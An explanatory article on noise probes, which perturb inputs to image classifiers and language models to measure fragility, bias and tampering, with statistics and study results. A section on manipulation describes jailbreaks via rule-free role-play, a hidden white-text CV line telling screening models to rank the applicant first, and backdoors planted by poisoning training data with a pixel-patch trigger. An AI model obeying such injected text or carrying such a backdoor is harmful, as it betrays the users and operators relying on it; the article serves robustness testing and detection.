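# Probing AI models with noisy inputs to reveal fragility and hidden manipulation

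## What is a noise probe, and what is it meant to reveal?

A noise probe is a test that changes the input of an AI model, usually many times and at random, and measures how the output changes. Each change, called a perturbation, might be random specks on a photograph, a typing error in a question, or a paraphrase. Testers mostly use noise probes to learn how reliable a model is. Some researchers also use them to look for tampering, such as a doctored image, a web page with hidden instructions, or a model sabotaged during training.

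Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, submitted a photograph of an antelope to Google's commercial image-labelling service. The service returned "Mammal" with a score of 92%, "Gazelle" with 91%, and six similar labels. They then added impulse noise, which sets a random share of an image's colour values to their minimum or maximum, so that the picture looks sprinkled with salt and pepper. With 10% noise, a person can still see the animal easily, but the service returned "Ecosystem" (84%), "Leaf", "Forest" and "Flower". After they ran the noisy picture through a simple averaging filter, the service returned the original labels with almost the same scores.

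One study added noise to 100 photographs, starting each at 5% and adding 5 points at a time until every label had changed. This took 14.25% noise on average, and 35% was enough for every photograph. The label for a teapot changed to "Biology" at 10%, and the label for an airplane changed to "Bird" at 20%. An output's sensitivity is how much it changes for a perturbation of a given kind and size, so the teapot label was more sensitive than the airplane label. An output is fragile if it changes under perturbations that should not matter, and both labels were fragile by that standard.

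Those results are old, and two years later *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) described the service as more robust, though rotation still changed its labels. Rotating one picture by 120 degrees changed its label from "Landmark" to "Architecture", which is vaguer but not plainly wrong.

Testers can treat a prompt, the text that a person gives a language model, in much the same way. Take an invented question: "A train leaves at 14:40 and the journey takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?" The right answer is 16:15. Two imaginary models might respond like this:

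| Version of the question | Stable model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 16:15 | 16:15 |
| Two typing errors ("A trian leaves", "the jurney") | 16:15 | 16:15 |
| Extra spaces between words | 16:15 | 15:55 |
| Five quotation marks before and after | At 16:15 | 16:15 |
| "If a 95-minute train sets off at 14:40, when does it get in?" | It gets in at 16:15 | 16:35 |

The stable model's wording changes but the arrival time it gives stays the same, so anyone running such a test has to decide beforehand what counts as the same answer.

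They also have to check that the perturbations are harmless. The changes in the table follow those in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which altered standard exams for language models. The paper counts a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions altered in the four ways most likely to do damage. It found five failures, leaving 99.8% intact. On a smaller sample, human experts and the automated judge agreed 94% of the time. The failures came from altering words that carry the logic of a question. Splitting "greater than", for example, can change what the question means, so a different answer doesn't show a fault in the model. Harmless changes still reduce accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, lost roughly 2% on MMLU,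 a widely used multiple-choice exam, from typing errors alone.

### Origins in software testing and physics

The practice of feeding junk to a system to see what happens is older than modern AI. On a stormy night in the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist in Madison, Wisconsin, was working on his office computer over a telephone line. As he recalled in his *Foreword for Fuzz Testing Book*, rain on the line was garbling his commands. He expected the noise, but was surprised that the stray characters crashed ordinary programs.

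Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, turned the accident into a method. They wrote a program called fuzz that produced streams of random characters, and fed its output to 88 standard programs on several versions of UNIX. Between about a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the version. The technique became known as fuzzing, and the flaws it finds have persisted. Miller and other colleagues repeated the study about thirty years later, and Wilson (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, reports that 12% of programs failed on Linux, 15% on MacOS and 19% on FreeBSD, because of the same kinds of programming error.

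Classic fuzzing has a simple test for failure. Under the rule in UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise, even if its response makes no sense. This rule doesn't help when a noise probe tests an image classifier, which will return a label for any grid of pixels, including pure static. The tester needs to compare the output with either the correct answer, if anyone knows it, or the model's own answer to the unperturbed input. The model's own answer is always available, but using it lets a model that is consistently wrong pass as stable.

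Researchers who study complicated physical systems have long added noise in increasing amounts and recorded how the behaviour changes, as Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020) explain in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*. Earlier work used this procedure on systems with hidden inner workings, to tell whether their erratic behaviour was chaotic (the product of fixed rules that magnify tiny differences) or merely random. The procedure is called titration, after the chemistry method of slowly adding a solution of known strength to an unknown one and noting when a reaction occurs. Erichson and colleagues applied it to neural networks to look for planted behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues did something similar when they raised the noise 5 points at a time. Increasing the noise in steps gives the tester a curve showing how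 the model's behaviour changes, whereas fuzzing gives only a pass or a fail.

### The model as a function

To draw such a curve, it helps to treat the model as a mathematical function. An image classifier takes an input x, which is just a long list of pixel values, and returns one raw score for each class that it knows. These raw scores are logits. A standard formula called softmax then turns them into probabilities: it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score. (Google's service evidently scored each label separately, since its percentages add up to far more than 100.)

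The difference between the logits of two classes is their log-odds. Suppose a classifier knows only gazelles, leaves and teapots, and a tester adds noise to a photograph of a gazelle in two steps. With invented numbers:

| Input | Gazelle logit | Leaf logit | Teapot logit | Log-odds, gazelle over leaf | Probability of gazelle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 4.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
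| Light noise | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 81% |
| Heavier noise | 2.0 | 2.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 37% |

Log-odds of 3.0 mean that the classifier gives "gazelle" about twenty times the probability of "leaf", because e cubed is about 20. The label changes only in the last row, when the log-odds drop below zero, but they had already halved in the row before. A tester who can see the scores therefore learns much more than one who sees only labels.

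Language models fit the same description. The input is the text so far, and the classes are all the words and word fragments that could come next, each with its own logit. On a multiple-choice question, the tester can compare the logits of "A" and "B" directly if the provider reveals them. Not every provider does, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology guide to attacks on AI. A tester who gets only text back has to run many versions of the prompt and count the answers.

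### Fragility, bias and manipulation

A change in the scores means different things depending on what the tester was looking for. The train question tests for ordinary fragility. Nobody has tampered with anything, the perturbations resemble the messy input real users produce, and the tester wants to know how often the answer changes.

A test for bias uses a more targeted perturbation. The tester changes only a detail of a loan application that should not affect the decision, such as a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity, and compares the two decisions. One reversal is weak evidence of bias, because a fragile model's decision may change even when a stray space is added. The tester has evidence of bias if, across many applications, approvals fall more when the name changes from one group to another than when it changes to another name from the same group.

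Deliberate manipulation is the hardest of these to test for. The tester compares how a suspect image, prompt or model responds to noise with how ordinary ones respond, hoping that tampering causes a detectable difference. For instance, a doctored image might lose its label under less noise than an unaltered one, or keep its label under noise that would change any other image's. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures that happen without an adversary, such as ordinary inaccuracy, from their subject. A noise probe cannot separate those failures from manipulation as neatly, because it takes the same measurement in both cases.

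### Where manipulation sits

Some manipulation is contained in a single input, so the attacker only needs to be able to submit one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user might tell a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character the forbidden question. In both cases, the tester has the suspect input and can perturb it directly.

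In other cases the user's prompt is harmless, but a document the model reads contains the attack. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in such material to redirect the model. A job applicant might add a line to a CV in white type, invisible on the page, to instruct any model that screens it to rank them first. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. They call this form indirect prompt injection, and use "prompt injection" more broadly for untrusted input that exploits its place alongside an application's own instructions. A tester can leave the user's question unchanged and perturb the documents, or remove them one at a time.

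Someone can also manipulate the model itself by planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In one experiment, Erichson and colleagues put a 3×3-pixel patch in the lower right corner of 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as a single target class. A network with a successful backdoor of this kind labels x + Δ as k for any image x, where Δ is the trigger and k is the target class. It labels images without the patch about as well as a clean network does.

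To plant a backdoor, an attacker needs some control over the training data or over the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Developers collect training data from all over the web, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the web domains on a dataset's list and replace their content. An attacker can also publish a poisoned model for others to build on, and the backdoor may survive their further training. A tester who does not know the trigger can perturb many clean images and see only normal behaviour, unless the backdoor also alters how the network responds to noise.

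The locations can also overlap. A planted word or phrase can work as a jailbreak for any request, so a problem that seems to be in one prompt can actually be in the model.

### Response and intent

The names for manipulation in the last few paragraphs all refer to somebody's purpose, but a noise probe measures only the model's response. Hosseini and colleagues mention that noise could do harm outside the laboratory, since a driverless car might misidentify objects in the rain, or a person might add noise to an indecent image to get it past a filter. Identical specks produce identical scores, whether or not someone added them deliberately. The researchers describe their noisy pictures as a form of adversarial example, which is fair because they added the noise to fool the service, though a faulty camera could produce an identical file by accident.

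Early fuzzing, which fed programs random characters, uncovered a kind of weakness that an attacker had already used. One of the bugs that Miller and colleagues found came from the same programming practice that the Internet worm had exploited in 1988 to spread from computer to computer. But only the weather had caused the crashes on Miller's phone line.

A result that shows nothing unusual is also ambiguous, because a model with a backdoor can behave normally until the trigger appears. Inferring tampering from a noise probe therefore requires other evidence, at least of how untampered inputs or models of the same kind respond, and preferably of where the suspect item came from. When the filter restored the antelope's labels, it showed that the specks had caused the wrong ones, but it could not show whether anyone had put the specks there, or who.

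## How is the noise chosen and the response measured?

Before running a noise probe, a tester has to decide what to change in the input, how strongly to change it, and what to record about the output.

Each kind of perturbation has its own condition for a valid test:

| Perturbation | How the tester makes it | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pixel noise | Add a random number to every colour value in an image | What a person can recognise in the picture |
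| Blending | Overlay the image with other images | The proportions of the blend, and the stock of clean images |
| Masking | Hide or remove part of the input | The evidence for the right answer, in the part that remains |
| Character edits | Swap, drop or replace letters | The words that a reader recovers |
| Paraphrase | Reword the text | The facts, numbers and conditions, and what the text asks for |
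| Change of format | Alter the spacing, punctuation marks or layout | The wording, the task, and the order of any answer options |
| Embedding noise | Add random numbers to a language model's internal representation of each word | The text, and the word that each representation is closest to |

### Perturbing images

Gaussian noise consists of random numbers that follow the bell curve, so most are close to zero and a few are large. *ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on making neural networks resistant to noise, scales every colour value in an image to between 0 and 1, adds an independent Gaussian random number to each, and resets anything below 0 or above 1 to the nearest limit. The strength of the noise is the standard deviation of the random numbers, which is roughly their typical size. The paper uses nine strengths, from 0.08 to 1.20. At 0.08, a photograph looks grainy. At 1.20, about two thirds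 of mid-grey values end up at one of the limits, and a wrong label is no longer evidence of a weak classifier, because a person would also struggle to identify the image.

The method comes from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applied 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Gaussian noise simulated poor light, and other kinds of damage simulated fog, frost and camera shake. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every noisy image also has slight compression damage. A tester who wants to measure the effect of the noise alone should compress the clean image in the same way.

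Blending, by contrast, should change the label of an ordinary image. *STRIP* (2019), a method for detecting images with a planted trigger, blends a suspect image separately with each of 100 images drawn at random from a clean set. If the suspect image is a handwritten 8 and the others include a 5, a 3 and a 0, the classifier's answers should vary, so a label that never changes is suspicious. However, *MISA* (2021) notes that the blends fall outside the range of normal images, and gives an example that the classifier assigned to a class matching neither original.

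Masking can add information as well as remove it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) blacked out small squares in ImageNet photographs and gave them to ResNet-50, a widely used classifier that scans an image with small filters. As the number of squares grew, the model responded more to the squares themselves, and its answers shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the answers had little to do with the photograph.

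The same paper avoided the problem with a vision transformer, a classifier that cuts an image into squares and processes them as separate items, so the tester can leave some out entirely. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also found that its vision transformers still labelled images correctly with squares left out, while ResNet-50 mislabelled masked versions of the same images.

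### Perturbing text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A change that a reader barely notices can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens. Tran (2026) catalogues 68 such changes in *perturber*, a software tool from IBM Research. Some are ordinary typing errors, while others are invisible, such as replacing a Latin "a" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Even tiny edits can change the meaning, as when dropping an apostrophe turns "it's" into "its". To avoid this, the edit that deletes common words like "the" keeps negations and logical words. Tran also marks eight changes as unsuitable for measuring robustness because they insert hidden instructions or otherwise alter the task.

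Tran had Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, judge whether each altered text kept its meaning. Changes to layout and padding passed every time, and edits to words passed 74% of the time. Changes from the unsuitable group passed only 15% of the time, so the judge was not approving everything. But the test used only six texts, and the judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which is almost certainly a different question.

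Paraphrases need the most checking because a language model usually writes them. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tells the paraphrasing model to keep every number, formula, unit and constraint in a maths problem. A program then compares the numbers in the two versions and triggers a new attempt if they differ. This catches a missing number but would miss a change from "at least 5" to "more than 5". To catch such changes, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) adds a second check, in which a model rejects any paraphrase that adds or removes a requirement.

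*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rewords only the question in each multiple-choice item and keeps the answer options in their original order, since moving them would be a second perturbation. The paraphrasing model refused to reword 31 of the 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language, and the researchers excluded them. Losing so few questions hardly matters in a general exam, but in a test made up of dangerous requests, refusals could remove many of the prompts the tester cares about most.

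Automated judges are helpful but not decisive. For *AgentRobustBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated 196 altered texts and found no shift in intent in any of them. *AgentRobustBench* still warns about short technical descriptions, where a paraphrase had turned "standard deviation" into "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a program given one instead of the other would return the wrong number. Romanou and colleagues compared ratings of paraphrases by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with those of three human experts on a five-point scale. The ratings differed by about a quarter of a point on average, and agreement was 0.68 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A tester who finds a surprising flip should read the paraphrase that caused it.

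Changes of format can also alter the task, even though they leave the words alone. Indentation is part of Python's syntax, so replacing spaces with tabs may break a program. Tran's catalogue also includes reordering the fields of a form that a model has to fill in. Reordering doesn't change which completed forms are valid, but if the "answer" field moves ahead of the "reasoning" field, the model has to answer before it has reasoned.

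A language model converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. A tester with access to the model's internals can add Gaussian noise to these numbers, as with pixels. Unlike typing errors, this noise can have any strength. However, a noisy embedding does not correspond to any text, so nobody can read it to confirm that the meaning has survived. As a rough substitute, the tester can check that each noisy embedding is still closer to its original token's embedding than to any other token's. The tester also has to set the strength separately for each model, since noise of 0.1 is trivial if the embedding's values are around 10 and overwhelming if they are around 0.01.

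Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, add noise to image classifiers' activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They treat input noise as a special case in which they add the noise before the first layer.

### Measuring the response

The simplest measure is the flip rate, which *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) defines as the share of cases in which the answers to the original and perturbed inputs differ. Older papers may use the term differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich call this share the "flip probability" and use "flip rate" for a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Here, "flip rate" always means the share itself.

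The flip rate shows instability that comparing exam scores can miss. When Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", about fifty of each model's answers changed. Every model's accuracy stayed almost the same because some right answers became wrong while some wrong ones became right.

Checking only whether the answer changes misses smaller shifts in probability, which the change in log-odds shows. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model's probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, so the log-odds of "yes" over "no" fall from 2.9 to 1.7, a change of −1.2. If there are more than two options, the tester can compare the probabilities of all of them before and after. One standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, the tester multiplies each option's original probability P by the logarithm of P/Q, where Q is its new probability, and adds up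 the results, which gives zero if no probability has changed.

Yang and colleagues simulated effects of known size and found that probability-based measures detected moderate effects reliably, while the flip rate detected them barely more often than it raised false alarms. But the probability-based measures require the model's scores, and they don't suit long free-text answers, which have no short list of options to compare.

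Entropy measures how spread out the predictions are. To calculate it, the tester finds the share p of copies that received each label, multiplies each p by its base-2 logarithm, adds up the results and reverses the sign. If every copy gets the same label, the entropy is 0. If half are labelled "gazelle" and half "leaf", it is 1, and four equally common labels give 2. Entropy does not depend on the original answer, so if noise changes the label of every copy of a gazelle photograph to "leaf", the entropy is 0 even though the flip rate is 100%.

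*STRIP* instead calculates entropy for each blended copy, measuring how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes, and then averages the results. Suppose the classifier gives four copies four different labels, each with near certainty. The entropy of the labels is 2 bits, but the *STRIP* figure is close to 0. The two measures cannot be compared, so anyone reporting a probe should state which one they used.

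A response curve plots any of these measures against noise strength, as in the titration curves of Erichson and colleagues. Ren and colleagues reduce such a curve to one number, the "escape noise", which is the lowest strength at which the model gives its original label in at most half of the runs. In one of their examples, the model still mostly labeled a typical photograph of a horse "horse" at a strength of 0.2, but it began to label an unusual one "bird" or "airplane" at weaker noise.

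A single number makes it easy to rank thousands of images, but it discards the shape of the curve. One model might lose a few labels at low noise and then decline slowly, while another holds steady at first and then collapses. Which one looks more fragile depends on the noise strength at which the tester compares them.

### What small noise does

For weak Gaussian noise, a short calculation predicts the response. Let f(x) be a single number that the model computes from the input x, such as the log-odds of "gazelle" over "leaf". Let n be a list of independent random numbers from the standard bell curve, one for each colour value, with mean 0 and variance 1. The strength of the noise is s. The gradient, g, is a list of slopes that gives how fast f changes as each colour value increases. Over a short distance, f changes almost in a straight line:

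f(x + s·n) ≈ f(x) + s·g·n

Here g·n stands for g₁n₁ + g₂n₂ + … over all the colour values.

Each random number averages zero, so the sum does too, and the mean change in f is zero. The noise raises the log-odds as often as it lowers them. To find the variance, note that multiplying a random number by g₁ multiplies its variance by g₁², and that the variances of independent terms add up. Multiplying the whole sum by s then multiplies its variance by s²:

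variance of the change ≈ s² × (g₁² + g₂² + …) = s²|g|²

The quantity in brackets is the squared length of the gradient, written |g|². The standard deviation of the change is therefore s|g|.

Take an invented image with only two colour values, whose slopes are 3 and 4. The squared length is 9 + 16 = 25, so the length is 5. At a strength of 0.1, the log-odds typically move by 0.5. If they start at 1.0, the noise has to push them down by two standard deviations to change the label, which happens in about 2% of copies. At a strength of 0.2 the push needed is only one standard deviation, and about 16% of copies flip. So a label can be fragile because its log-odds were small to begin with, or because the gradient is long. (Someone who chooses the direction of the change, instead of leaving it to chance, can do much more damage.)

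In 2020, Erichson and colleagues checked the formula by adding 1,000 random draws of noise to the inputs of image classifiers. The logits varied by the predicted amount when the noise was weak enough.

Gradients are harder to compare between models because their length depends on the units of the input, as Shu and Zhu (2019) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*. If an engineer stores colour values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every slope becomes 255 times smaller, although the classifier behaves exactly as before. Shu and Zhu propose a measure of sensitivity that stays the same under any such rescaling.

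The formula becomes less accurate as the noise grows. Under the formula, noise doesn't change the average log-odds, so it could never make the network classify more than half the copies of a gazelle photograph as "leaf". If the network classifies 90% of them as "leaf", the straight-line approximation has failed. Erichson and colleagues reasoned this way when they found a network whose average logits drifted towards a single class as they added noise. They concluded that the drift had to come from the network's nonlinearity, which means that its slopes vary from one input to another.

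For example, if f(x) = x² and x starts at zero, the slope there is zero, so the formula predicts no change. But noise in either direction increases f, and the average rises by s². Clipping has a similar effect on images. A pure white pixel cannot get brighter, so noise can only darken it, and a bright picture becomes darker on average.

With very strong noise, the input no longer affects the answer. Ren and colleagues prove this for noise added to activations. They split the numbers in the last layer into a part that grows in proportion to the noise and a part that depends on the input but stays within a fixed limit, so the growing part eventually decides the label. Clipped pixel noise has the same result, since almost every colour value ends up at 0 or 1 with about equal probability, whatever it was before. The label then depends only on how the classifier responds to random noise, so it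 can provide information about the classifier but not about the photograph.

### How many probes are enough?

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent probes and sees no flips. If the true flip rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the flip rate is below about 1%, but not that it is zero. The 95% upper limit after a run without flips is roughly 3 divided by the number of probes, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes.

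The margin is much wider when some answers flip. With 20 flips in 100 probes, the estimate is 20%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points.

This arithmetic holds only if the probes are independent. Three hundred noisy copies of one photograph give a good estimate for that photograph but almost no information about others. If a tester writes ten paraphrases and runs each thirty times, the result still depends on only ten wordings.

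Fewer copies may be enough for a quick comparison between images. *STRIP* recommends adding copies until the spread of entropy among clean images levels off. For a small classifier of traffic signs, it levelled off at about ten copies.

### Separating the perturbation from chance

Language models can give different answers to the same input, a difficulty that image classifiers don't usually present. The model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one.

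*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 attempts by six AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps. An agent's success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between runs, and setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

The remedy is to run the original prompt many times unchanged and count how often the answer varies, which gives a repeat-run baseline. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 18 of 20 such runs. The tester then writes 20 paraphrases, runs each once, and gets 12 correct answers.

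| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 20 runs | 18 | 2 |
| 20 paraphrases, one run each | 12 | 8 |

The fall from 90% to 60% is not quite statistically significant at the conventional threshold of 0.05. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables like this one, assumes that the wording made no difference and that the ten wrong answers landed at random among the 40 runs. Under that assumption, the probability that two or fewer would land in the top row is 3.2%, and the probability of an equally lopsided split the other way is also 3.2%. The two-sided p-value is therefore about 0.06. The model may well be fragile, but 40 runs are too few to settle it. With twice as many runs and the same percentages, the p-value would be about 0.004.

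Invalid paraphrases can weaken the result further. If two of the eight failures came from paraphrases that changed the question, the tester would have to drop them, leaving 12 correct out of 18 and raising the p-value to about 0.12.

*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) removes one segment of a prompt at a time and runs the original and each shortened version ten times. It keeps a prompt only if at least 70% of the original runs give the same answer, so that a later change is more likely to come from the missing segment than from chance. But this filter excludes the prompts on which the model was least consistent, which a tester looking for fragility might want to keep.

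Repeat runs can show that a change to the prompt affected the answers, but not which aspect of the change was responsible. Any edit alters both the content and the wording, so Yang and colleagues also compare it with a harmless paraphrase of the same size, because larger paraphrases cause more flips. When the researchers raised the share of altered tokens from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of a small Llama 3.1 model from 2024 rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question. Newer models are sensitive to rewording too. DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, changed 14.1% of its answers on 919 medical exam questions when the researchers paraphrased one sentence in each.

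Matching the size is easy for small edits but much harder for large ones. To match a one-token change in a patient's message, the paraphrasing model replaced "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache". When the original edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target.

Yang and colleagues tried both baselines on 100 medical cases, using two Llama 3.1 models, three yes-or-no questions and four kinds of edit, such as adding hesitant phrases like "I think". For the repeat-run baseline, they collected ten answers to each original and ten to each edited version, then shuffled the twenty answers 10,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. In 14 of the 24 combinations of model, question and edit, the observed difference was larger than chance could plausibly explain. In 12 of those 14, the edit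 had no clearly greater effect than a paraphrase. Some of the drop from 14 to 2 may occur because the paraphrase comparison is stricter and uses different measures, but the researchers do not estimate how much.

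## How much do harmless changes to a prompt alter a language model's answers?

In 2024, Sclar and colleagues found that changing the separators, capitals or spacing in test questions, without changing their meaning, could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points (cited in Sadrieh's 2026 master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). The models they tested are now old, and newer ones usually lose much less. The two commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested, both from 2025, lost 6 to 9 points to the most damaging edits and almost nothing to some others.

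### Drops on standard exams

Romanou and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models, whose weights anyone can download. The open models were three from the Llama family (2024) and three from Qwen 3 (2025). The researchers tested all eight on six multiple-choice exams: MMLU, ARC and GPQA (science), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

The edits fall into four groups. Word-level edits include typos, missing common words, extra spaces, and split or merged words. Padding adds five quotation marks, spaces or new lines before and after the question. Added text might be a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase, or an explanation of the question. The fourth group is paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

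This table shows each model's average accuracy on the original exams and how many percentage points it dropped with the worst edit in each group. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
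| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | none |

GPT-5 ran with its reasoning set to the minimum, so it can probably do better than this.

The word-level edits caused large losses, but they were also heavy. Every word had a 50% chance of getting a typing error, a far higher rate than in most people's typing. The edit that lowered Claude's score most inserted runs of up to ten spaces at random places, including the middle of words. Milder changes did much less damage. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered Claude's score by 0.2 points and no open model's by more than 1.1, although GPT-5's fell by 3.7. When the researchers varied the number of typing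 errors for two of the larger open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as errors increased.

Six exams are also a small sample, so the estimates are imprecise. Romanou and colleagues resampled the exams and found a 95% interval of 4.1 to 17.2 points around GPT-5's loss of 9.3. The interval for its loss from paraphrases was 0.7 to 12.4 points.

Paraphrases barely affected most of the other models, and Llama 3.1 70B scored about two points higher on them. The researchers suggest that the models may cope well with rewording, or that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by rewording them in more standard language. Questions reworded by a person might be harder.

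Combined edits can lower scores far more than single edits. Some pairs lowered Qwen 3 8B's MMLU score by about 45 points, and the effect of a pair could depend on which edit came first.

Uneven losses can also change which model ranks first. A single edit altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. For example, Qwen 3 8B beats the 4B version by 2.8 points on the original questions but trails it by 6.5 when the questions have quotation marks around them. Many of the changes are smaller. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67 after padding with quotation marks and 0.91 after the researchers added spaces around punctuation. Adding spaces hardly moved the average scores, so it probably swapped models that were nearly tied.

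### Hard questions and fragile answers

A model can get a question wrong because it doesn't know the answer, or because of how someone happened to word the question. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues score every version of every question as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then split the variance of those scores. If p is the share of a question's versions that the model gets right, then:

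total variance = variance of p across questions + average of p(1 − p)

The first part is large when the model gets every version of some questions right and every version of others wrong. The second is large when the model gets some versions of a question right and other versions of the same question wrong. Suppose a model answers three questions in four versions each. It gets every version of one question right, every version of another wrong, and half the versions of the third right. The share of versions it gets right, p, is therefore 1, 0 and 0.5 for the three questions, so the first part is 0.167, the second is 0.083, and the total is 0.25. The brittleness score is the second part's share of the total, here one third.

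The score was about a half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the two commercial models. When calculated separately for each exam, it exceeded a half on MMLU and GPQA, while question difficulty mattered more on the other four.

A brittleness score of 50% can make a model seem less reliable than it is. A model could answer 99 of 100 questions correctly in every version and the remaining question correctly in half of them. Its accuracy would be 99.5%, but its brittleness score would still be 50%, because the score measures wording's share of the variance, however small the total. The score also depends on the edits, since harsher ones automatically raise it. Because the researchers ran each version only once, they treat wording's share as an upper limit that includes some chance variation. The score can also understate brittleness, because it ignores switches from one wrong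 answer to another.

Sadrieh's results suggest that testers are unlikely to solve the problem by finding one good wording and sticking to it. In tests of four models, a single template (the fixed text around each question) was rarely the best or worst for every example. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from the combination of a particular template with a particular example. Sadrieh got better results by changing the training. When a model learns from several wordings of the same instruction, they often push its weights in opposite directions. Resolving those conflicts nearly halved the variability for individual examples in fully retrained models.

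### Edits as movements inside the model

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) explains the effect with much the same calculus that predicts how an image classifier responds to weak noise. It treats the language model as a continuous function. Text is discrete, since there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "cap", but the model turns it into hidden states (the activations that pass between layers), which can vary smoothly.

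Let h₀ be the hidden state for the original prompt and h₁ the one for the edited prompt, so the edit moves the state by Δh = h₁ − h₀. Let L(h) be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to some next token, usually the correct answer. As before, g is the gradient, now of L. A first-order Taylor expansion treats L as a straight line near h₀:

L(h₁) − L(h₀) ≈ g·Δh

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·Δh can never be larger than the two lengths multiplied together. To the accuracy of the straight-line approximation, then:

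|L(h₁) − L(h₀)| ≤ |g| × |Δh|

For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, and the slopes of L with respect to them were 3 and 4, |g| would be 5. An edit that moved the state by a distance of 0.2 could then change L by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1, which would multiply or divide the token's probability by about 2.7. The change would be that large only if the edit moved the state directly along the gradient or against it. An edit that changed the two numbers by 0.16 and −0.12 would also move the state by 0.2, but it would change L by 3 × 0.16 − 4 × 0.12 = 0.

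The bound is therefore the largest effect that a harmless change to the prompt could have. Liu and Chu measured it in 11 small models from 2024 or earlier, the largest with 4 billion weights. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the hidden states of two equivalent prompts grew from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the bound from rising. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier in which images of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers. They conclude that language models are sensitive because they fail to group equivalent prompts in this way.

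That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A high upper bound on the change in output doesn't mean that the change is large. The Taylor expansion is reliable only over short distances, and Liu and Chu report long ones. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven. They scaled the classifier's hidden states to length 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart, whereas a distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. Some of the growth may just reflect larger numbers in later layers.

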